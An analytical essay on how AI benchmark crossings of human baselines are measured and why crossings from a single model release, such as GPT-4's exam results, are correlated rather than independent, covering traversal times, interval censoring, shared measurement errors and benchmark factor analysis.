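# Why human baselines passed by a single AI model release are not independent observations

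## Human baselines and the time AI takes to cross the human range

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence largely by running AI systems on benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand photographs to label or a few hundred chemistry exam questions. A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, such as novices, average adults or experts. A *crossing* is the first time any AI system scores above a given baseline. For decades crossings came one at a time, each from a program built for that one task. The chess program that passed the best human players, for example, could do nothing else. Now a single general-purpose model can pass human baselines on dozens of benchmarks on the day of its release. Statistically, those crossings could be dozens of pieces of evidence about AI progress or something closer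 to one, and the difference affects every estimate that starts from a count of crossings.

Whether a model passes a human baseline depends on which people were tested and how. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions and ran 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, human accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across the viewing conditions. The same team reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of this kind and found no human baseline in 52 of them.

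People differ in ability, so one baseline cannot describe the whole range of human skill. The *human range* on a task is the span from a beginner to the best people, and the *traversal time* is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to past its top. A shorter traversal time means a higher traversal speed. *Acceleration* is a rise in the rate of progress over calendar time. For crossings of the human range, it means that traversal times are shorter for later tasks than for earlier ones.

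### ImageNet as the model case

AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, has worked out how long AI took to cross the human range on a handful of tasks. Its method is easiest to follow in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by Rick Korzekwa. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the yearly contest that used it, a program named five of a thousand possible categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if the true label was among the five.

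Korzekwa needed a bottom and a top for the human range, and a date for each. For the bottom, people at AI Impacts and a few of their friends, five in all, did the task with no time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, and the median, 81%, became the beginner level. The top came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), who had trained two people for the task. The first practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong. The second practised on 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so the 5.1% error rate was the best human score available, and a talented person with months of practice might well do better.

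The dates then follow from published results. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%, worse than the beginners' 19%. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 15.3% in 2012 and so passed the beginner level. In 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reported 4.49%, just under the trained annotator's 5.1%. From 2012 to 2015 is three years. (A Microsoft paper from February of the same year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), had already reported 4.94%, so the year comes out the same. Its authors warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.)

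The three-year estimate depends on which people define the human range, and hardly at all on which paper is chosen. If the weakest of the five beginners marks the bottom, the 2011 contest winner narrowly passes it, and the crossing takes four years. If the strongest beginner marks the bottom, no contest winner passes it until 2014, and the crossing takes one year. If the second trained annotator had been the only one, AI would have passed the top in 2013, also after one year. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which estimated the crossing time separately, set the beginner level at about twice the trained annotator's error rate and the superhuman level at half that annotator's rate, and found that the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017. Three years is therefore a reasonable central figure, with an uncertainty of a year or two that comes purely from deciding who represents the beginners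 and who represents the best.

### Five other tasks

AI Impacts applied much the same recipe elsewhere, with longer histories and mostly worse records.

| Task | System at the bottom | System at the top | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Bernstein's program, 1957 | Rybka 1.2, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | early programs, before 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts | Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook, 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
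| StarCraft | early bots, 1998 | AlphaStar, 2018 (high professional level only) | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 2012 | the 152-layer network of He and colleagues, 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | first automated detector, 1996 (already near expert level) | Google's algorithm, 2016 | 20 years, for the expert end only |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by Katja Grace, dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had an Elo rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. Elo ratings measure playing strength. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. Most people would date the end to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which would make the crossing 40 years long. Grace did not use that date because winning one match does not make a machine the stronger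 player overall. The start date is less certain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it.

In Go, it is also easier to date when AI left the human range than when it entered. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie. By October a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100, which makes 2017 a fairly safe date. Early Go programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The start date therefore rests on informed guesses, some of them by David Fotland, who wrote one of the successful programs.

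Part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's draughts program had reached beginner level by 1956 is a story that a demonstration to shareholders raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. At the top of the human range, Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title in 1994 when Tinsley withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as "somewhat unreliable", which seems right.

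The StarCraft figure is better read as a lower bound. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its start date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. That date refers to the original 1998 game, whereas AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played the sequel. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. By October 2019 DeepMind claimed it could defeat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), a very high level but still below the top of the human range.

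Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye, fits the scheme worst. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives "around ten years", but the dates on the same page, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The first algorithm was also already close to the experts. It caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while individual eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. Google's algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Because the twenty years began near expert level, they can't be compared with a time from beginner to champion. Studies of this kind often lack a beginner baseline. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit hold'em poker, from Loki in 1997 to Cepheus in 2015, but that period has to start from "better than average" because developers tested poker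 programs almost entirely against professionals.

### Why anyone collects these times

The time AI takes to cross the human range bears on an argument about how much warning people will get before AI far surpasses them. In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the village idiot and Einstein are much closer in intelligence than people think. They seem far apart when people compare only humans, but they are almost together on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and minds well beyond any human, because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design. If the effort of building AI follows that scale, a machine will take a long time to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once.

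Scott Alexander described the dispute in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. He had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and Go seemed to support it because programs that had never won a professional game became overwhelming world champions in six months. But Grace's longer histories showed that chess programs had improved gradually for about fifty years, and that Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo's leap.

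Grace (2015) also gave a theoretical reply in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, arguing that similar brains do not make the step from a weak mind to a strong one easy to engineer. By analogy, if a yard is full of rocket cars of one design and some barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank, mending one takes an afternoon. Somebody who has built a car from scratch that crawls at the same speed may be two centuries of engineering away from a fast one. If people differ mainly because harmful mutations have damaged different parts of a shared design, the similarity of their brains gives little information about how long AI will take to cross the human range.

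Alexander thought this left something unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. One alternative in the post is that machines are far above people on some parts of a task and far below on others, and average out to the human range. But it would be odd for the average to land there so often. Another is that human variation really is as wide as the mouse-to-human gap. The post doesn't settle the question. The width of the range matters because, according to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, a later discussion post, it determines how long people have between AI that matters economically and AI that could threaten their existence.

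The historical record supports Grace's view on the tasks it covers, though ImageNet fits less well. It is less clear how far the record applies to new systems. AI Impacts itself notes in *The range of human intelligence* that the cases it knows best are board games, and that past crossing rates are a weaker guide if machine performance now improves in a substantially different way. General-purpose models arguably do improve differently. In *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people and general models on a common scale, using 30 mostly technical and scientific benchmarks. It estimates that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

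That looks like a fast crossing, about three years for a large part of the range, but this reading assumes that all the scores reflect a single capability. When the Lab allowed for four separate skills in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), it found that models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by the end of August 2026, while human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. Anyone adding these results to the older list has to decide whether to count them as one fast crossing, a few, or one per benchmark.

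### When two crossings count as two

The decision depends on whether the observations are *independent*, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The two ImageNet annotators both labelled the same 204 images. The first got 11 wrong and the second 24. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to get the same image wrong about 1.3 times (204 × (11/204) × (24/204)), but this happened 5 times. Some images are hard for anybody, and in 2 of the 5 cases Russakovsky and colleagues thought the official label itself was wrong, an error that counts against every test-taker. The correlation between the annotators' errors is still weak, at about 0.25, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they failed on exactly the same images, though the figure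 is rough because the counts are small. The second annotator therefore added a good deal of new information.

The same reasoning applies to crossings. Rybka passed the best chess players in 2006, but this did little to help predict when a program would do the same at Go, which took another 11 years and quite different methods. The older crossings are not perfectly independent, though. Those for ImageNet, retinopathy, Go and StarCraft all ended between 2015 and 2018, all four systems relied on deep neural networks, and DeepMind built two of them. But each crossing required a separate system trained for that task, and any one project could have failed while the others succeeded. A general-purpose model removes that separation, because its developer runs the same trained system on every test.

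In its strong form, the thesis is that a *release*, the publication of one model version with its scores, is one observation even if the model passes dozens of human baselines. This is literally true only if the crossings are perfectly correlated, so that any one of them determines the rest. If they were independent, each crossing would be a separate observation, despite the shared release date. The more strongly the crossings are correlated, the closer the thesis is to the truth.

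## How one model release produces many crossings at once

Crossings from the same release are correlated for several reasons. One trained model causes all of them, the public learns about them on one day, and a single measurement mistake can change many of the scores. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each passed people at a single game. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3 came with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it matched or beat every other model, an example from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress.)

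Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the steps behind such a table. The AI company trained one large language model, a neural network that learns from text, on a single mix of web pages, other datasets and material from other models. It then trained the model further to act as an assistant (post-training). On 9 June 2026 it published results on about fifty tests, including software repair, olympiad mathematics, organic chemistry and running a simulated vending-machine business. Unless it noted otherwise, Anthropic ran these tests on the finished model. Better training data could therefore have raised all of these scores, and a failed training run would have left no model to test.

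Sometimes even a release is too small a unit to treat as an independent observation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained network with different safeguards, so counting them separately would count one training run twice. Their scores are often nearly identical. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots, and they scored 80.0% and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test.

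Epoch AI describes two ways that scores from a common training run could be related. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve scores by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately and put the results into one model because customers want them all. Crossings would then share a budget and a release date, but a failure in the mathematics training would not affect the coding score. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI sees as slight evidence for the contingent view. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but they would in either world. Treating all the crossings from one release as a single observation is much more accurate in the deep world.

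### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes enough exam results to count the crossings in one release. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 the same 34 exams and contests, from the bar exam for American lawyers to wine theory for sommeliers. For 26 of them, it also estimated a percentile, the share of human test-takers who score lower. If we treat the median, or 50th percentile, as the typical test-taker, the 26 divide as follows.

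| Position relative to the median | Exams | Which |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 below, GPT-4 above | 6 | bar exam, LSAT (law school admission), GRE Quantitative (graduate school admission), biology olympiad semifinal, AP Chemistry, AP Macroeconomics |
| Unclear for one of the models | 4 | AP Calculus BC, AP Physics 2, AP Statistics, AMC 12 |
| Both above | 12 | both SAT sections, GRE Verbal and Writing, eight AP exams |
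| Both below | 4 | AP English Language, AP English Literature, AMC 10, Codeforces |

The unclear cases are mostly due to coarse grading. AP exams, which American pupils take for university credit, have only five grades. GPT-4's 4 in calculus puts it between the 43rd and 59th percentiles, so it could be above or below the median. The list of 34 results therefore contains between six and ten new crossings of this baseline. GPT-4 could also read images, which GPT-3.5 could not, but the six clear crossings remain when GPT-4 is given only text.

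OpenAI also ran the multiple-choice sections on GPT-4 before and after post-training, and the average scores were 73.7% and 74.0%. Nearly all of the exam ability therefore came from the original training on text, which is good evidence for a common cause. Scores on individual exams changed more than the average. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, a difference of only eight questions, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of only four.

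However, the crossings are not perfectly correlated. GPT-3.5 was clearly below the median on twelve exams. GPT-4 passed the median on six of these, stayed below it on four, and may or may not have passed it on the other two. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam, half of which is written answers, but that result would not have helped predict its score in AP English Literature, where it remained between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

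A single ability could explain that split if the four remaining exams demanded more of it. It less easily explains the results on AMC 10 and AMC 12, two school mathematics contests in the same series. GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on AMC 12, from 30 to 60 points out of 150, but scored lower than GPT-3.5 on AMC 10, with 30 points to its 36. Each contest has only 25 questions, so luck may account for much of the difference. Even so, these results look like several closely related observations, not one observation repeated.

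### GPT-5.4 and the baselines it had inherited

Later releases raise a different problem, because many of the human baselines they beat are no longer new. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares the model directly with people on two benchmarks, OSWorld-Verified and GDPval. In GDPval, graders compare a model's spreadsheets, presentations and other work products with those of professionals in 44 occupations.

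OpenAI also gave a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The human baseline for GPQA comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems passing experts. When researchers built the full GPQA question set in 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
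|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties against a professional | about 50% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% to 74% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 72.4% | 47.3% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had already passed the first two baselines, although the GDPval comparison slightly overstates both models' performance because OpenAI counts ties in their favour. Only the desktop test shows an apparent new crossing, from 47.3% to 75.0%, and other companies' systems had already scored almost as high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% at its own release, according to heise's *GPT-5.4*, a German technology news article. Earlier still, on 16 December 2025, Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-operating agents, announced a score of 72.6% on OSWorld, against a human baseline of 72.36%.

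GPT-5.4 therefore beat people on three benchmarks but added no first crossing on any of them. The date of the first desktop crossing is harder to settle. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), still places AI below people on OSWorld, with a best score of 66.3%. Simular's agent led people by about a quarter of a percentage point and Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, margins small enough to be due to chance. By June 2026 the exact date mattered much less, because all five models in R&D World's comparison scored between 78.7% and 85.4%. Counting each of those results as a separate crossing would count the same event five times.

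### Two release dates for every crossing

Outsiders can test a model only once its developer has released it. They know that AI passed a baseline at some point between two releases, but not when. Statisticians call such data *interval-censored*. The uncertainty is greatest when a new model jumps over the whole human range in one step. Let t₀ be the release date of the old model, which is below the bottom of the range, and t₁ the release date of the new one, which is above the top. If progress reached the bottom on date b and passed the top on date h, both dates lie between the two releases:

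t₀ < b ≤ h ≤ t₁, and therefore 0 ≤ h − b < t₁ − t₀.

The traversal time, h − b, is at most the gap between releases, and the scores give no lower bound above zero.

The bar exam is an example. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human test-takers by about 17% on average across 107 sample exams from the multiple-choice part. OpenAI later put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile on the full exam and GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, at about the 90th. Suppose that the human range runs only from the 20th percentile to the 60th, which is much narrower than the span from a beginner to the best. Counting from 1 December, AI crossed that range in at most 103 days. The two scores are equally compatible with a crossing that took a week and one that took almost the full 103 days.

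The other five clear crossings in GPT-4's exam results depend on the same pair of models, so they have the same start and end dates. Averaging these six identical intervals gives the same interval. The dates of the older milestones were also uncertain, but each task had its own record. A mistake in the dates for Go did not affect the dates for chess, so such mistakes could partly cancel in an average.

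A more extreme jump came in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a player learns to handle unfamiliar environments. GPT-5.6 Sol, covered in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its successor, Astra, scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI launched Astra no earlier than August, since it tested the model on software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

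If 7.8% is below the human range, AI crossed that whole range within a few months. The only intermediate score OpenAI listed was 30.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A dataset that recorded "a few months" as the time AI took to cross the range would treat the developers' release schedule as a property of the task. More frequent releases would also shorten the recorded times, which can look like acceleration even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

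Release dates can also lag behind capabilities, because developers have their models for some time before anyone else does. OpenAI ran the biology olympiad semifinal on a version of GPT-4 saved on 16 December 2022, and it scored in the top 1% of test-takers. So the company had this capability at least 88 days before the release, in the same month that outside researchers were reporting GPT-3.5's failure on the bar exam. The interval between two public releases shows when the best public model passed a baseline, but an unreleased model may have passed it months earlier. This error can affect every exam in the release together.

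### Measurement errors that several scores share

If test questions appear in the training data, which researchers call *contamination*, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. The same training data lies behind a model's score on every test, so one lapse in filtering can inflate many scores. OpenAI checked for contamination by searching GPT-4's training data for three random 50-character passages from each exam question. It found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions, 73% of the AP US History questions and both GRE writing tasks.

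The matches seem to have done little harm here. Without the matched questions, GPT-4's estimated LSAT result rose from about the 88th percentile to the 97th, and GPT-4 stayed above the median on all six exams with a clear crossing. The search could still miss a question that appears in the training data in slightly different words, and this limitation applies to the whole set of exams. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally trained GPT-4 on parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and left that benchmark out of its results.

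The way a developer sets up a test can matter as much as the model. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised in programming, scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, well below the human baseline of 72.4%. When OpenAI then gave the same model screenshots at their original resolution, its score rose to 74.0%, above the baseline. OpenAI mentions no new training between the two results. The same change would probably have raised the model's score on any other test that relies on small details in screenshots.

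Some shared errors come from more mundane inconsistencies in the testing code. In the GPT-4 exams, OpenAI's code extracted multiple-choice answers by one method for some exams and by a slightly different method for others. OpenAI noticed this afterwards and believed the effect was minimal, which is plausible. But all the GPT-3.5 results came from the second method, while most of GPT-4's results with images came from the first, so any bias would have affected many of the comparisons between the two models at once.

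Developers also do much of the grading. OpenAI marked GPT-4's technical written answers itself, using official rubrics, and had one or two contractors mark the essays. If a company is generous to its own model, or knows best how to get good answers out of it, the model benefits on every test the company runs. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the strongest headline crossings come from the companies that made the models, though the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which had official grading, is an exception. Stanford HAI also cites cases where models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own.

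### The bar exam, recalculated

GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam became the best-known result from its release. Eric Martinez, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the true figure was closer to the 68th percentile. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected that conclusion, according to the VnExpress news report *Stellar or so-so?*.

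Both sides can accept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and still disagree about its percentile, because the body that writes the exam publishes no official percentiles. The 90th-percentile figure is consistent with a conversion chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and these repeat takers score lower than test-takers overall. Martinez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test-takers.

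| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written part only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The figures for first-time test-takers and for those who passed are estimates, because Martinez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and work out its width from published pass rates and score distributions. Still, a figure in the 60s is more believable than 90, because first-time or July test-takers are a fairer comparison than a group made up largely of people who have failed before.

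Whether this removes a crossing depends on the baseline. GPT-4 is above the median test-taker in every version of the calculation, and GPT-3.5 is far below, at about the 2nd percentile among first-timers, so the count of six clear crossings doesn't change. If the baseline is the median person who passed the exam, GPT-4 falls just short and there is no crossing. On the written part, there is no crossing even against the July group.

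Most of this correction is specific to the bar exam. OpenAI took many of its other percentiles from official score distributions, so the badly chosen Illinois chart doesn't affect the results for the GRE or the biology olympiad. But Martinez also found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam when the prompt included worked examples with explanations than when it contained only the question. OpenAI used such examples across its multiple-choice exams, so they could have raised GPT-4's scores on many of them.

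The choice of comparison group can also affect results for later models. Anyone who uses the February chart to convert a later model's bar exam score will overstate that model's percentile too. An error in a human baseline can therefore link crossings from different releases, even if the models come from different companies and share no training data.

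## How closely benchmark scores rise together

When one release passes several human baselines, those results have a common origin, but they may be strongly or weakly correlated. The best evidence of how strongly comes from tables of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, a model that passes one human baseline will probably pass many, and the extra passes add little information.

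### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

Most studies of these tables use *rank correlation*, which compares the order in which two benchmarks place the same models and ignores the size of the gaps. For n models it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two benchmarks agree on the order of five models, except that the top two trade places and so do the bottom two. Four ranks then differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

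Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both numbers) and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a model's rank on a coding test, for example, is almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. The correlations for individual pairs are less reliable because some pairs have only five models in common, and two unrelated orderings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

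*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger and more consistent table, copied on 6 July 2026 from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through the same tests in the same way. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the mean rank correlation was 0.79. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

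According to Zhu, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that scores on twelve tests had a mean correlation of 0.73 across 591 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a lower mean of 0.64 among 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Correlations between pairs of those tasks varied widely. Two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

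All of these figures describe scores, but a model either passes a human baseline or doesn't. Reducing scores to passes and fails lowers the correlation. If scores on two benchmarks follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, and each human baseline falls at the median model, then the correlation between the two passes is (2/π) × arcsin(r). A correlation of 0.79 between scores becomes 0.58 between passes. This is only a rough guide, because real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly. The correlation would be lower still if one baseline were much harder to pass than the other.

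### From many correlations to one factor

Twelve benchmarks form 66 pairs, and researchers usually want to know whether a single quantity could account for the correlations in all of them. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When Epoch AI did this with the data behind its capability index, the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so it is close to a plain average.

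A large first component mostly restates a high average correlation, so someone who cites both is largely citing the same fact twice. If p benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is exactly (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. For twelve benchmarks at 0.79 that gives 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found.

*Factor analysis* is a related method that separates what benchmarks share from what is unique to each. It treats every score as a sum of a few hidden factors, each multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder that belongs to that benchmark alone. The sum of a factor's squared loadings is the variance it accounts for. Zhu used three factors, which accounted for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance. The first factor therefore accounted for 7.79/10.45 = 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variance that benchmarks share. Each of the 12 benchmarks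 contributes one unit of variance, so the same factor accounted for 7.79/12, or 65%, of the total variance, which also includes what is unique to each benchmark.

Researchers disagree more about how many factors there are. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape. By this rule, Zhu's data have one factor and Kearns's have five. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in data from 29 models and 27 tasks. Using a different rule, a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in data from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. These differences probably come as much from the choice of tasks and rules as from the models.

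The first factor's share is also sensitive to how scores are scaled. A common adjustment, the logit transformation, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch up. In Zhu's data, it raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. In Kearns's data, it split a factor with 72% of the common variance into three with 41%, 37% and 14%. (Kearns attributes the original factor to model size, but the split occurred even without a term for size.) Used alone, Zhu's first factor explained only 11% of the variation in scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis, while a plain average of the other scores explained 77%. I would put more weight on the average correlations than on any factor's share.

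### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one quantity accounts for most of the variation, it should be possible to put every model and every benchmark on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale, and Epoch AI keeps a version of it up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The central equation is

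score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A fitting procedure estimates all three from the scores alone, without release dates. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

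Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's capability minus this difficulty, C − D, is 4.6, so its expected score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966), or 72%. The other expected scores use the same equation. The last column uses an invented human baseline of 70% on both benchmarks.

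| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (C = 130) | A model at C = 140 | GPT-5 (C = 150) | C needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 23% | 39% | 59% | 156.0 |
| ARC-AGI | 4% | 25% | 72% | 149.4 |

Solving the equation for C gives the capability at which AI crosses a human baseline h: C = D + ln(h/(1 − h))/α. A model at 150 would therefore pass the 70% baseline on ARC-AGI but miss it on WeirdML, even though a single number determines both scores. A jump from 130 to 160 would cross both baselines at once. If the equation held exactly, passing on WeirdML would guarantee a pass on ARC-AGI, but not the reverse. So even with one underlying capability, a second crossing can help narrow down the value of C, but it can't provide evidence about anything else.

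The equation fits the scores fairly well, though not exactly. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, since most models have not been tested on most of the benchmarks. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own domain.

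Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles the weight the method gives its questions, although this adds no new information. Counts of crossings have the same weakness. A test can supply five crossings if its five sections are scored separately, but only one if it has a single overall score.

### How release dates inflate the correlations

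Models released years apart differ on almost every test, and this alone can produce a high correlation between benchmarks. Suppose there are three generations of three models each, and every newer model beats every older one on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks rank the models within each generation in opposite orders. The rank correlation within every generation is then −1. Across all nine models, the squared rank differences sum to 24, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8, which is higher than Epoch AI's median.

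Epoch AI urges caution about its own figures because its benchmarks cover different ranges of models. One covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

Even a current leaderboard has a strong time trend. Zhu used three clustering algorithms to group 409 model configurations by their scores, and two groups fit best with all three. One such split had 302 weaker configurations with a median release date of September 2025 and 107 stronger ones with a median of March 2026. Stage of progress was the most obvious difference between models, even though the medians were only six months apart.

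Whether to remove this trend depends on the question. Anyone predicting whether a much newer model will beat an old one on several tests should leave it in. But someone using crossings to estimate the speed of progress already has a time trend in the calculation, and needs to know whether a model ahead of the trend on one benchmark also tends to be ahead on the others. The correlation with the trend removed is the better guide to that.

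Zhu adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then repeating the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu reported that the drop narrowly missed the 15-point threshold set in advance for a substantial effect, but I would give that little weight because the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results. After the adjustment, parallel analysis still found a single factor.

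Release date explained about half of the variance in Zhu's first factor. If it also explained half of the variance in each of two benchmarks, it alone would give them a correlation of 0.5. As a rough estimate, adjusting for release date would then reduce a correlation of 0.79 to (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

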